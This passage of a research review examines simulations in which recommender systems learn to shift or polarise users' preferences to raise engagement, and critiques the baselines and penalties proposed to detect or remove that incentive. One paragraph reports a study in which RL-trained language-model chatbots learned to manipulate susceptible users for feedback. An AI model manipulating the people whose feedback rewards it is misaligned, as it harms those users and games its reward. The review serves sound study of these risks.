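Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, reran the news environment with 100 random seeds and removed the incentive to change readers' interests. Those interests could still change, but the outer loop scored each learner as if they hadn't, so learners got no credit for making readers more predictable. Another version scored learners by the interests readers would have had under a random recommender, and a third assumed that each reader's favourite interest grew slightly by itself.

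All three versions slowed the drift in interests by similar amounts, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. This supports the original finding that the outer loop selects for influence. But interests still drifted, and even a random recommender changed them somewhat, because readers always become more interested in what they see. Context swapping reduced drift at first, then increased it as the learners became more accurate.

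Farquhar and colleagues call a system stable if a recommender with no incentive to change users is unlikely to harm them by accident. The news environment isn't stable. A real platform might not be either, for instance if the content a person finds most interesting would also radicalise them.

*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) gives a starker example of users' opinions drifting when the recommender does no planning. Each user's opinion lies between 0 and 1, and the recommender shows content that matches it. Users who start above 0.5 move towards 1, and those who start below move towards 0. In a simulation of 100 people over 30 steps, more varied recommendations reduced this polarisation but also reduced engagement.

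### Polarising readers to get later clicks

Kasirzadeh and Evans study a recommender that does plan ahead. They use the term "user tampering" for manipulating a person's opinions as part of a policy to maximise long-term engagement. Their analysis uses a causal influence diagram, in which arrows show which variables affect which. A recommendation A affects the record of clicks S, which determines the reward R. A recommendation can also affect the reward through the user's hidden preferences θ:

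Aₜ → θₜ₊₁ → Sₜ₊₂ → Rₜ₊₁

This path shows that the recommender could affect its reward by changing users' preferences. Kasirzadeh and Evans call tampering "learnable" if some such change would also increase the expected reward. Learnability does not establish that a trained policy will tamper.

Their simulated users see 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. At the start, they click with these probabilities:

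| User | Left-wing article | Centrist article | Right-wing article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing article, even without clicking it, the simulator multiplies their probability of clicking left-wing articles by a random "polarisation factor" that averages more than 1. Right-wing users respond to left-wing articles in the same way, and centrists don't change. The main text gives a cap of 0.75 on the probabilities, but the appendix gives a cap of 1. Kasirzadeh and Evans cite research by Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found that seeing opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

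Influencing the user increases total clicks only if the polarisation factor is large enough, and the paper doesn't give its value. Thirty left-wing articles would get an average of 12 clicks from the strong-left user. Starting with one right-wing article instead immediately loses an average of 0.3 clicks, so it raises the total only if the factor averages more than about 1.026. With a constant factor of 1.1, seven right-wing articles would bring the user to the cap of 0.75, and the total would rise to about 18 clicks.

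The recommender used tabular Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.999. It observed only how many articles from each source it had shown and how many the user had clicked, not the user's preferences. Kasirzadeh and Evans tested the trained policy on each user 10,000 times. With left-wing users, it mostly showed left-wing and centrist articles for the first quarter of the session, which revealed their preferences. It then switched mainly to right-wing articles for the second quarter, although these users rarely clicked them, and to left-wing articles for the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and the pattern also appeared with users who weren't in the training set.

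Centrists, whose preferences can't change, mostly received the centrist articles they already liked. The contrast with users whose preferences can change is good evidence of exploitation, because if polarisation didn't increase the recommender's reward, training would be unlikely to make it show so many unpopular articles after it had learned what the user liked. The paper proposes a more direct test, retraining the recommender on users whose preferences can't change, but doesn't report results for it.

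A simple baseline earned similar rewards by choosing sources at random for the first ten steps and then sticking with the most successful one. Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude that the recommender could have done about as well without exploiting tampering. But they acknowledge that the baseline also polarises users by accident. About three of its ten random articles come from the opposing side, which at a factor of 1.1 would raise the strong-left user's probability of clicking left-wing articles from 0.40 to about 0.55. A baseline that learns about users without showing them opposing articles would be a better comparison.

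Scoring items by the user's initial preferences, the fix from the two-topic example, would require a model of those preferences here. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that such a model would poorly serve someone who later became interested in politics on their own. *Discovering Agents* (2022) points out that if the model learned from past clicks, its predictions would depend on how people react to recommendations, so the recommender could still be adapting to its own influence on users.

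### When changing beliefs brings no extra clicks

In his master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Matthew Sparr extended the idea to deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network instead of a table. Each simulated user has a belief between −1 (left) and 1 (right). Articles within a distance of 1 pull the belief towards them, and more distant ones push it away. These effects grow as a user clicks more, and users may leave if they see too many articles they don't want to click.

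Sparr tested each recommender on 1,000 simulated users:

| Recommender | Clicks that earn a reward | Click rate | Users who left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | 17% | 100% |
| Simple rule | – | 61% | 20% |
| Deep Q-learning | All | 60% | 15% |
| Deep Q-learning | Far left and far right only | 59% | 18% |
| Deep Q-learning | Lean left, centre and lean right only | 51% | 23% |

The recommender that earned a reward for every click changed users' beliefs only slightly on average. In this simulator, the probability of a click depends on how far the article is from the user's belief, so users with extreme beliefs are no more likely than moderate users to click an article that matches their beliefs well. The recommender therefore gains little by changing users' beliefs, even though those beliefs can change.

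When only clicks on extreme articles earned a reward, the recommender first built up engagement with milder articles and then switched to extreme ones. It moved most users to the ends of the scale, although almost half of those in the centre quit. The users and the algorithm were unchanged, so the new reward explains the difference. The overall click rate was only one percentage point lower, so an operator who tracked only clicks would hardly notice the manipulation. But Sparr directly rewarded extreme clicks, so the result doesn't show that maximising ordinary engagement leads to polarisation.

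### A society where discontent creates engagement

*Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (Carvalho, 2021) simulates a social network of cooperators and defectors. Neighbours play a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. People tend to copy neighbours who are doing better and to replace neighbours who defect with new ones chosen by the recommender.

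One recommender gets a reward for each neighbour replaced, a stand-in for engagement. The "aligned" recommender gets a reward based on the final number of cooperators. People want to replace only defectors, so the first recommender can get more reward by influencing people in ways that leave them discontented with their neighbours. The recommender affects how people behave, but their wish for cooperative neighbours stays the same. The model is therefore more a test of harm to a society than of induced preference shifts.

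Carvalho studied societies of 10, 30, 100 and 500 people. Recommenders that maximised engagement usually left few cooperators, but in the society of 30, the best of them left about half the people cooperating. Runs usually ended early, apparently once everyone behaved alike. If so, a recommender could get more replacements by keeping a society divided than by filling it with defectors, which might explain the result in the society of 30.

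In another experiment, 1,000 people could switch to a neighbour's recommender. An aligned recommender competing with the "engagement maximiser" grew from 10 per cent of users to about 56 per cent. Carvalho concludes that competition generally helped the society, but these runs used fixed rules in place of the trained recommenders. The "engagement maximiser" suggested random people. It averaged about 71,000 replacements when it was the only recommender, compared with 418,000 when the two recommenders competed. Because this rule was so far from maximising engagement, the experiment is a poor guide to how a real engagement maximiser would fare against competition.

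### Is the result built in?

One objection is that these designers build simulators in which influencing users works and is rewarded, and then report that recommenders do it. Krueger and colleagues accept part of this, saying that shifts occur in their news environment "by construction". *Simulation as Experiment* (2021) criticises recommender simulations more broadly, arguing that methods vary so much, and are so poorly explained, that results are hard to interpret, generalise or replicate. The unreported polarisation factor and the impossible click rule are examples of poor explanation.

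Krueger and colleagues reply that their experiments compare algorithms under a known incentive. The designer rewards influence, but that doesn't determine which algorithms will exploit that incentive. In the prisoner's dilemma, for instance, the same incentive had almost no effect on REINFORCE until they added an outer loop. The reply is convincing for comparisons between algorithms, but it doesn't show that real people would change in the same way, which is an assumption built into the experiments.

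Evidence from real platforms is less clear. *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) describes the evidence for the first three ideas in its title as mixed, with definitions that vary between papers. In the field experiment reported in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, a campaign reinforced the engagement patterns it was meant to weaken. This happened because the recommender had learned more about people's existing tastes, not because it had learned to change them.

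Real users may also resist being changed, whereas the users in the news and politics simulators cannot notice that they are changing and respond. In *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025) model people who deliberately consume less recommended content to protect their opinions. They prove that this can prevent or limit unwanted shifts while people still benefit from the platform. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) applies the idea to social networks. It cites surveys in which people report choosing content strategically, and psychological models in which opinions return to a baseline after a temporary change. If polarisation faded in this way, the Q-learning recommender would have less time to benefit from its unpopular articles.

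On the other hand, manipulation could increase a recommender's reward even if only a few users were susceptible. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) trained chatbots on feedback from simulated users. Its results suggest that reinforcement learning may teach chatbots to manipulate the users whose feedback rewards it, even if they are a very small part of the population. Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender also treated users differently, polarising partisans while giving centrists what they already liked.

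Recent work in control theory examines the incentive without training a recommender. *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) derives the best recommendations mathematically from a model of how opinions spread. The operator's objective rewards engagement and penalises outcomes such as polarisation. If engagement has too much weight, opinions can grow more extreme without limit, disagreement can increase, or there may be no best policy. A follow-up, *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026), identifies a basic mechanism behind such effects, in which recommendations can make opinions more extreme and extreme opinions may in turn bring more engagement. This approach can show which objectives make influencing users optimal, but not whether a recommender learning from clicks would learn to do so.

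## Can a simulator tell an unwanted preference shift from a natural one?

A simulator can measure how far a recommender moves users' preferences from a baseline, but researchers have to choose the baseline, and none proposed so far separates welcome changes from unwelcome ones. Researchers need a baseline because even a random recommender can change what people like, as one did in the news environment that Krueger and colleagues built. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues scored recommenders against the preferences users started with and against those they would have developed under random recommendations. A recommender trained for long-term engagement scored badly against both.

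### Preferences on a circle

Each user in the study has a single preference, which is a direction on a circle. Every item also has a direction, and engagement is the cosine of the angle between the two. It is 1 for a perfect match, 0 at a right angle and −1 for opposites. A slate is a mixture of content, perhaps concentrated around 60 degrees or spread evenly. At each step the user picks one item, with a probability proportional to

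(share of that content in the slate) × exp(β × engagement).

β sets how consistently users follow their own preferences, and it varies with those preferences. It peaks at 1 for preferences at 80 degrees and at 4 for preferences at 270 degrees. For users shown an evenly mixed slate, the calculated average engagement is 0.45 at 80 degrees and 0.86 at 270 degrees. Both users would value a perfect match at 1, but the user at 270 degrees picks fewer poor matches. A recommender therefore gets more engagement from users whose choices are more predictable.

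The rule for changing preferences comes from an economic theory by Bernheim and colleagues, in which people drift towards tastes that are convenient to have. The simulated user first guesses what future slates will contain by cubing each topic's share of the current slate and rescaling the results to total 100 per cent. If the current slate were 60 per cent politics and 40 per cent sport, the user would expect future slates to be 77 per cent politics. The user then values each possible new preference by the engagement it would bring, judged partly by current preferences and partly by the new ones. The user is more likely to adopt a preference with a higher value.

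A parameter called "mindset flexibility", set to 0.9, splits the weight between the two judgements. In the printed formula, it is the weight on current preferences, so raising it would make users less flexible. Anyone rebuilding the environment should check which weight the code uses.

This user is a good subject for a manipulation test for two reasons. First, the slate changes the user's preferences, so even items the user doesn't pick can have an effect, whereas SlateQ assumes they have none. Second, the user has to pick something at every step and cannot leave, so a recommender can't raise engagement by prolonging sessions, as SlateQ probably did.

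The users' preferences start near 130 degrees, with a standard deviation of 20. Under a random recommender, they stay fairly spread out and drift towards 80 degrees, the nearer peak. A recommender can get more reward by shifting them the other way, to 270 degrees.

### Measuring the distance

The study measures the distance between the preferences that a recommender induces and a set of "safe" preferences as

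D = Σₜ E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · vₜ],

where xₜ is the item the user picks at step t, uₜ is the user's actual preference and vₜ is the safe one. The product xₜ · uₜ is the engagement that the item brings, and xₜ · vₜ is the engagement it would have brought if the user had kept to the safe preferences.

Suppose a recommender has moved a user's preference from 130 to 270 degrees, and the user picks an item at 270. Actual engagement is 1. The item is worth −0.77 under the user's initial preference, so this step adds 1.77 to the distance. If random recommendations would have left the user's preference at 80 degrees, the item is worth −0.98 under that preference, and the step adds 1.98.

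Carroll and colleagues call initial preferences a very crude baseline, because people's tastes change anyway. Their other baseline is the natural preference shift, which would ideally be the change in a user who knew about all the available content and had full control over how their own preferences developed. Nobody can collect data from such a user, so the researchers substitute one who sees random slates, which at least removes the recommender's control.

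The penalised recommender's reward is engagement minus a multiple of each distance. If both multiples are a third, the reward weights three scores equally: engagement by current preferences, by initial preferences and by natural preferences. For the user in the example, the three scores for an item at 270 degrees sum to 1 − 0.77 − 0.98 = −0.75. If the user's preference had settled at 105 degrees, halfway between the two baselines, the scores for an item at 105 degrees would sum to 1 + 0.91 + 0.91 = 2.81.

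### Engagement up, everything else down

The recommenders trained directly on the simulated users, with a discount factor of 0.99 for the long-horizon versions and 0 for the myopic ones. Each score is the average session total over 1,000 sessions.

| Recommender | Engagement | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
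| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender got 31 per cent more engagement than the myopic one. It concentrated users in one region of the circle, where the items they picked had slightly negative value according to their initial preferences. The myopic recommender pushed users in the same direction, but much less. Here, unlike in the RecSim studies, the simulator's record of preferences shows where the extra engagement came from.

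The penalty raised the long-horizon recommender's summed score from 6.33 to 16.05. This is weaker evidence that users are better off than it looks, because the penalised recommender was trained to maximise that same sum. The increase shows that training can find a high-scoring policy. The claim that users benefit depends on whether the score measures benefit well, and on plots in which the penalised recommender's users stay closer to both baselines.

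Engagement fell by 30 per cent, to below the level of the unpenalised myopic recommender, though Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight. Companies that treat a 0.01 per cent change in retention as meaningful would be unlikely to accept that. The penalised myopic recommender did better than its unpenalised version on every measure, including engagement. It doesn't plan, so the gain in engagement was probably a lucky side effect of following the other two scores.

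The distance measure can be negative, as it is for the penalised long-horizon recommender. Its users' choices were worth 6.21 by their initial preferences but only 5.28 by their current ones, so its "distance" from the initial preferences is −0.93. The measure compares how well the chosen items suit the user's current preferences with how well they would have suited the baseline preferences, rather than measuring how far the preferences have moved. A recommender could therefore change someone's preferences, keep recommending items that suit the old ones, and receive a bonus instead of a penalty.

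### Estimating preferences that nobody can see

A real platform has no record of users' preferences to score against, so the researchers also tried to recover them from slates and choices alone. They generated 10,000 sessions of ten steps each and used 7,500 for training and 2,500 for validation.

They trained a small transformer to read a user's history and output a probability distribution over the user's next preference, as a mixture of bell-shaped curves on the circle. The choice formula combined this distribution with the next slate to predict what the user would pick, and training rewarded accurate predictions. The training data included no preferences, but the network could predict choices well only by tracking something that worked like a preference.

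The program forecasts how preferences would develop under a new recommender by averaging many simulated runs. At each step of a run, it draws a slate from the recommender, draws a choice from the network's prediction, and adds both to the history. The natural-shift baseline needs an extra step because the user in the log has already seen another recommender's slates. A second network estimates the user's initial preference from later choices, and a third then predicts how that preference would develop under random slates.

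The learned model predicted users' next preferences almost as accurately as calculations that used the simulator's true rules. Its forecast of the natural shift for 1,000 users also looked much like the real shift. Its counterfactual predictions for individual users were somewhat less accurate. Using the model to train and grade recommenders was a harder test.

| Penalty | Users in training | True sum | Estimated sum |
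|---|---|---|---|
| None | True simulated users | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| None | Learned model | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Both distances | True simulated users | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| Both distances | Learned model | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The estimates correctly rank both penalised recommenders well above both unpenalised ones. A penalised recommender trained entirely on the learned model did almost as well with the true users as one trained on them directly. Carroll and colleagues say the ordering of the policies stays the same, but the two penalised recommenders swap places.

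The estimates are much less reliable for detecting unwanted shifts. For the unpenalised recommender trained on the true users, the learned model estimated the score by initial preferences at 1.28 instead of −0.08, and the score by natural preferences at 2.05 instead of −1.09. An operator who investigated only negative scores would have missed this recommender. The learned model also predicted that the penalty would reduce engagement by 3 per cent, when the true reduction was 30 per cent.

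The network underestimated the effect of a sustained push, probably because the logs contained few or no examples of one and it had to extrapolate. This kind of gap affects every simulator learned from data. In half of the logged sessions, slates were drawn at random from 72 concentrated mixtures, and the other sessions mostly had evenly mixed slates. If the logging program drew afresh at each step, the chance that all ten slates in a session would be centred within 30 degrees of 270 is below one in ten million.

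In another respect these logs are better than real ones, because the logged slates never depended on what the user had picked. The network therefore could not make the error in the earlier tent example. The study doesn't test whether the method works on logs from recommenders that tailor each slate to the user.

### The assumed choice model

The method works only if someone supplies the formula that links preferences to choices. Suppose a user picks one of two items 73 per cent of the time. With β at 1, the formula implies that the user values that item 1 point more than the other, but with β at 4, the implied difference is 0.25. Because the choices are the same in both cases, more data on that pair cannot show how strongly the user prefers the item. The researchers concede that several different beliefs about preferences may predict the same choices. They say this caused no problem in their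 experiments, where the shape of the network's output was a good enough guide.

They also gave the network a formula with the wrong values of β. Its estimates remained close to those made with the true rules, though larger errors in β made them worse. A wrong formula also tended to predict choices less accurately, which a platform could observe and use to improve the formula. But the test only changed the size of β around the circle. It still assumed that people choose, on average, what they prefer, which might not be true of a compulsive user.

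The researchers openly chose a setting in which long-horizon training would lead the recommender to shift users' preferences. They put the most profitable preference far from where almost everyone started. If users had started near 270 degrees, the recommender would have had little incentive to move them, because serving their existing preferences would have been nearly as profitable as changing them. The experiment therefore tests whether the measures can detect manipulation, but does not estimate how often manipulation would occur.

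### What would have happened naturally?

Random slates are a questionable stand-in for natural change, because their effect on people depends on how exposure affects taste. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) distinguishes models learned from data, such as the transformer, from models taken from existing literature. In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) take theirs from psychology and formalise three well-known effects. They criticise the 2022 study that adopted the theory of convenient preferences for not discussing whether the theory applies to recommender systems.

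Mere exposure is the tendency to like things more as they become familiar. In one experiment, people rated the shape of a product about 0.2 points higher on a seven-point scale for each additional time they had seen it. In the model, the user's preference π moves a fixed fraction of the way towards each recommended item v:

change in π = γ(v − π).

When γ is 0.1, the value Curmei and colleagues use in simulations, 35 per cent of the original preference is left after ten random recommendations and 12 per cent after twenty. The rest is an average of random items, which largely cancel one another out, so a folk fan who received random recommendations would end up with little preference for any genre.

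If a recommender showed this fan only folk, the fan's taste would not change. But after ten steps a folk song would be worth 1 by the fan's actual preferences and about 0.35 by the "natural" ones, so the natural-shift baseline would penalise the recommender for preventing a shift. The initial-preference baseline would register no shift, which is a good argument for using both baselines.

Hedonic adaptation, the tendency of people's happiness to return to its usual level, implies a different natural course for preferences. In the model, they move a fraction of the way back to a personal baseline at every step, whatever the recommender shows. Suppose that fraction is 0.01 and the corresponding rate for mere exposure is 0.1. A recommender that showed one item forever would move the user's preferences 91 per cent of the way to it. If it then stopped, half of the shift would fade in about 69 steps.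 Because the same measured shift could be lasting under one theory and temporary under another, an experimenter must keep observing the user after the recommendations end to find out which it is.

The third effect is operant conditioning, in which people come to like what turns out better than they expected and dislike what turns out worse. Simulated users with this rule went through cycles. A recommender that always showed the best current match made them keener and keener until their expectations caught up, after which they lost interest and eventually took up something else. A comparison of preferences at the start and end of a session could catch these users at any point in the cycle. (The printed formula for surprise subtracts the current rating from the past average, so a pleasant surprise comes out negative. The accompanying description has the opposite sign and is presumably what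 the researchers intended.)

Curmei and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether any of these rules fits real recommendation data, and they know of no psychological evidence for the cycles. But the rules show that what counts as a "natural" preference shift depends on the rule we assume for how people change.

Simulations by Curmei and colleagues also undermine the common practice of checking that users consume varied content instead of measuring their preferences. When tastes are fixed, one family of recommenders provably achieves the best possible trade-off between engagement and diversity. They compared this family with a recommender that shows only items lying in the direction in which the user's preferences have just been moving. This recommender did worse when tastes were fixed, but under mere exposure it did better on both engagement and diversity, because it led users around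 the space of content and they came to like each new region as they reached it. An operator who tracked only those two measures would prefer the recommender designed to change users' preferences. Scoring the recommendations by users' initial preferences would reveal the problem, since items spread evenly around a circle have an average value of zero to a user whose preferences have not changed.

### Removing the motive

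Farquhar and colleagues instead try to keep the recommender from being rewarded for shifting preferences. They call a part of the world, such as political beliefs, "delicate" if it is hard to specify what it should be and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. Their path-specific objective rewards an agent for the effects of its actions, except those that pass through the delicate part.

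They illustrate the path-specific objective with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path brings a reward of 1. A short path would bring 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes them and collects 10. The path-specific objective calculates every reward as if the person were still standing where they are now, so the short path is worth nothing even after a push, and the agent takes the long one. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the short path becomes worth 10 and the agent takes it.

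The same objective would favour A for the two-topic user, as would a frozen record of initial preferences. But if a friend led the user to prefer B, the recommender would switch to B, which answers Kasirzadeh and Evans's objection to frozen records.

The two approaches have different weaknesses. A path-specific recommender gets no reward for changing users, but it also gets no penalty for changing them by accident, and in the news environment readers' interests kept drifting under it. The penalty in the 2022 study covers accidental changes too. But a third of the weight in that study's objective is still on engagement as measured by current preferences, so a large enough gain in engagement could outweigh the penalty for a shift.

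Path-specific objectives also depend on simulation. Farquhar and colleagues explain that, beyond a single step, no experiment on real users can identify these effects without further assumptions, because nobody can observe how a person would have responded to a recommendation if it had changed everything except their preferences. A simulator can calculate that response directly. Someone still has to decide which variables are delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues consider a complicated ethical decision.

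### Changes that people want

Neither approach can identify a good change in preferences. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) call the idea of penalising unnatural shifts promising but its execution lacking, and they make a similar criticism of path-specific objectives. They argue that a recommender needs information about users' meta-preferences, which are preferences about what to prefer, to distinguish people who are glad it changed their taste from people who are not.

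Someone may dislike mushrooms but want to like them. A recommender that gradually changed their taste would be helping them, yet under both baselines in the 2022 study this would count as a deviation unless random recipes had the same effect. Someone with a guilty pleasure has the opposite problem of enjoying something they wish they didn't. These preferences about preferences, or meta-preferences, tend to be more stable than ordinary ones. For example, a nearby burger restaurant may change what a person wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy.

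Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could predict how an item would change someone and ask for consent first, much as film classifications warn viewers about content. They admit that this would not end manipulation, because a recommender might change the user's meta-preferences instead. To model the proposal, a simulator would need another user variable to record these meta-preferences. The same rise from 0.4 to 0.9 would then count as welcome if the two-topic user wanted to like B and unwelcome if they wanted to avoid liking it. None of the environments described so far has such a variable.

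By 2024, Carroll and colleagues had become more critical of both baselines. Using initial preferences as the standard can keep people from changing for the better. If a man already believes in conspiracy theories when the system records his preferences, the best policy by that record is to keep him believing, and to draw him back if he changes his mind. The natural-shift baseline avoids some of this, but it doesn't account for the value of helping people improve on the course they would have taken anyway. It can still reward harmful influence if the person's natural preferences favour it. Having no recommender, which the baseline is meant to imitate, is also hard to define on a platform that has to show people something.

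They compared eight ways of deciding whose preferences should count, and found that each either permitted undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical. The most cautious accepts a policy only if every possible version of the person would rate it at least as highly as the system doing nothing. If "nothing" means always showing A to the two-topic user, always showing B fails. The later user would rate B at 9.0 and A at 5.0, but the initial user would rate B at 4.0 and A at 5.0. Policies that pass this rule never harm any version of the person by that version's own standards, but the rule would often leave a recommender with nothing it could do. It would also forbid the mushroom lessons if the early ones were unpleasant enough.

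### Overuse instead of unwanted tastes

A designer can avoid the question of a baseline by deciding in advance which behaviour is unhealthy. *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) simulates people prone to overusing social media. The simulated user moves between healthy states, neutral states, short and long sessions on the platform, and the after-effects of overuse. A short session has a 50 per cent chance of turning into a long one.

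Each user learns in two ways at once. A habit system repeats what has paid off before, and a planning system works out where actions lead. The user combines their values for each action:

Q = β × Q(planning) + (1 − β) × Q(habit),

where β now measures how far planning governs behaviour. Suppose planning values opening the app at −2 and habit values it at 3, while doing something else is worth 0. The user opens the app whenever β is below 0.6, even though the planning system knows better. Choc-Kale could not represent such a person.

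The recommender also has two parts. One earns a point when the user accepts a recommendation and loses one when the user rejects it. The other earns a point when the user stays away from content and loses one for prolonged use. In the "paired-trained" version, feedback to either part updates both. Livella and colleagues ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each type of user and classified behaviour in blocks of 200 steps.

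With a recommender built only for engagement, most users in the population with highly addictive content became addicted, while users in the population with mostly harmless content gradually left. The two-part recommender reduced addiction, but over time many users gave up the platform entirely. Slowing the engagement part's learning made the balance more stable. Paired training stabilised it further, and the benefit persisted when the number of items rose from 4 to 16. The published summary describes these results only in words, so the size of the improvement is unclear. The comparison was also an easy one, because the baseline was a deliberately aggressive recommender with two engagement-seeking parts.

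The design works because Livella and colleagues label the states themselves, which gives the recommender a definition of prolonged use and the experimenter a definition of healthy use. Such labels are at least plausible for time spent on an app, but they would be much harder to agree on for a change in someone's politics or taste in music. The model doesn't simulate changes of that kind. It fixes how addictive the content is for each population and lets only the users' habits and plans develop. A recommender that kept everyone's sessions short would therefore pass this test even if it steadily changed what they liked.

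## Do users simulated by language models have a lasting state?

The simulators described so far mostly store a user as numbers and change those numbers by fixed rules. Since 2023, researchers have also built simulated users from large language models, the programs behind chatbots. These simulated users store most of their state as text, which lasts from one step to the next. In most designs, recommendations add to the user's memory but do not change the description of the user's tastes. A few designs let recommendations rewrite that description, and one experiment comes close to measuring an induced preference shift.

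*Autonomous Information Seeking* reports that these simulators grew from 13.3 per cent of papers on language-model agents in recommendation in 2024 to 24.7 per cent in 2025.

### A user made of text

A language model's parameters stay fixed during a simulation, and the model retains nothing between calls, so the surrounding program has to store any lasting state and supply it in later prompts. The program usually keeps a profile, which describes the person's traits and tastes, and a memory of past items and reactions. At each step, it prompts the model with the profile, part of the memory and a page of recommendations. The model predicts whether this person would click, rate something, continue or leave, and the program records the prediction.

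Wei, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Mirroring Users*, write the user's choice as a probability

P(aᵢ | Prompt(M, L)),

where aᵢ is the choice of item i, M is the stored text about the user and L is the slate. The language model acts as the choice model, and the rule for editing M is the transition model. A slate can affect later choices only if the program writes something about it into M.

### SUBER's fixed profiles

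*SUBER* (Corecco, Piatti and colleagues, 2024) is an early environment for training recommenders by reinforcement learning on users simulated by a language model. The model writes each user's profile from a sampled age, hobby, job and set of genres. One user, Emily Johnson, is a 37-year-old detective who collects compact discs, likes romance and horror, and finds action and comedy too chaotic. When the recommender picks a film, the program retrieves similar films from Emily's history, and the model predicts her rating. The program gives the recommender that rating as its reward and adds it to Emily's history.

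This loop never changes the profile, and Corecco and colleagues describe their users as static. Recommendations can still affect later ratings through the user's history. In one test, they filled users' histories with high or low ratings for a series such as James Bond, then checked whether another film from the series got a matching rating. The small model Mistral 7B scored about 0.67 out of 1. But most tests put only three past films into the prompt, so having watched a hundred thrillers would affect a rating little more than having watched three.

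SUBER can also add random noise to ratings to imitate "concept drift", meaning interests that change over time. This noise has no direction and doesn't depend on what the recommender shows, so it makes users inconsistent rather than giving them new tastes. Another mechanism reduces the reward for repeating an item to roughly

r × q^(n/Δt),

where r is the rating, n is how often the user has had the item, Δt is the time since the last occasion and q is between 0 and 1. With q at 0.5, a film rated 8 that the user has seen twice is worth 2 after one unit of time and 4 after two. This is a form of fatigue, and the program doesn't store the reduced value.

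Corecco and colleagues trained four learning methods for 1.6 million steps each. The best, A2C, received an average rating of 7.93 out of 10, and 49 per cent of its top recommendations matched the genres in users' profiles. DQN gave everyone practically the same list, but it still averaged 6.79, and 42 per cent of its top recommendations matched. Ratings therefore depended only partly on individual taste, which limits what a recommender could gain by changing users' tastes.

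### Reasons written in advance

Calling a language model at every step is slow. In *LLM-Powered User Simulator for Recommender System*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) call it only beforehand, to list reasons why people might like or dislike each item. A majority vote among two rules and a statistical model then determines whether the simulated user likes a recommendation.

One rule counts the reasons for liking an item that match reasons the user liked earlier items, then counts the matching reasons for disliking it. The larger count decides the rule's vote, and a coin toss settles a tie. The other rule matches reasons by meaning rather than by exact wording. The statistical model, SASRec, learns from sequences of past interactions. In one example, a user who had disliked a loud fried-chicken restaurant was recommended a pancake restaurant that was also loud. Both rules voted against the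 pancake restaurant, which overrode SASRec's vote for it.

The user's state includes their history, so a recommender can change later votes by adding to it. Suppose a user has liked one restaurant for being child-friendly and disliked two for being loud. The counting rule gives a loud, child-friendly restaurant one vote in favour and two against. If the recommender first gets the user to like two quiet, child-friendly restaurants, the same restaurant gets three votes in favour and two against. An experimenter can trace this change to particular words but, as with other simulators learned from logs, can't tell whether the user's taste has changed or the model has only learned more about it.

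On real data, the simulator's AUC was 0.674, compared with 0.658 for KuaiSim and 0.643 for SUBER. The language model's reasons therefore improved AUC only slightly over KuaiSim, which doesn't use a language model. Each inference took 0.76 seconds, compared with 0.53 for KuaiSim and 2.42 for SUBER.

### UserMirrorer predicts one choice

Wei and colleagues instead trained language models on real choices. For each recorded choice, a strong model and a weak model wrote ten accounts of how the person might have decided, covering what prompted them, what they noticed and how they weighed the options. The team favoured cases where the weak model was much less certain than the strong one, and discarded those where no account led to the real choice. About 10,000 examples were enough to train a small model. The resulting system, UserMirrorer, was tested on picking the item a real person chose from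 a list of five, where guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time.

| Model | News, with the lists people saw | The seven other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, untrained | 19.9% | 22.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, trained as UserMirrorer | 34.0% | 55.0% |
| GPT-5 | 33.2% | 42.2% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview | 34.8% | 47.7% |

The news column reports the harder test. For the other datasets, Wei and colleagues had no record of what else each person saw, so they mixed the real choice with alternatives they selected themselves. Some of the larger gains, such as the rise to 87 per cent accuracy on books, may come from learning to spot a real choice among artificial alternatives.

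UserMirrorer predicts one choice from an existing history but has no transition model, so another program would have to determine what that choice changes. The simulated user also has to pick something, because Wei and colleagues leave non-interaction and departure to future work. The model's explanation for a choice may be that the user is bored, but the boredom does not carry over to the next step unless the surrounding program saves it.

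### Daily life and "evolving tastes"

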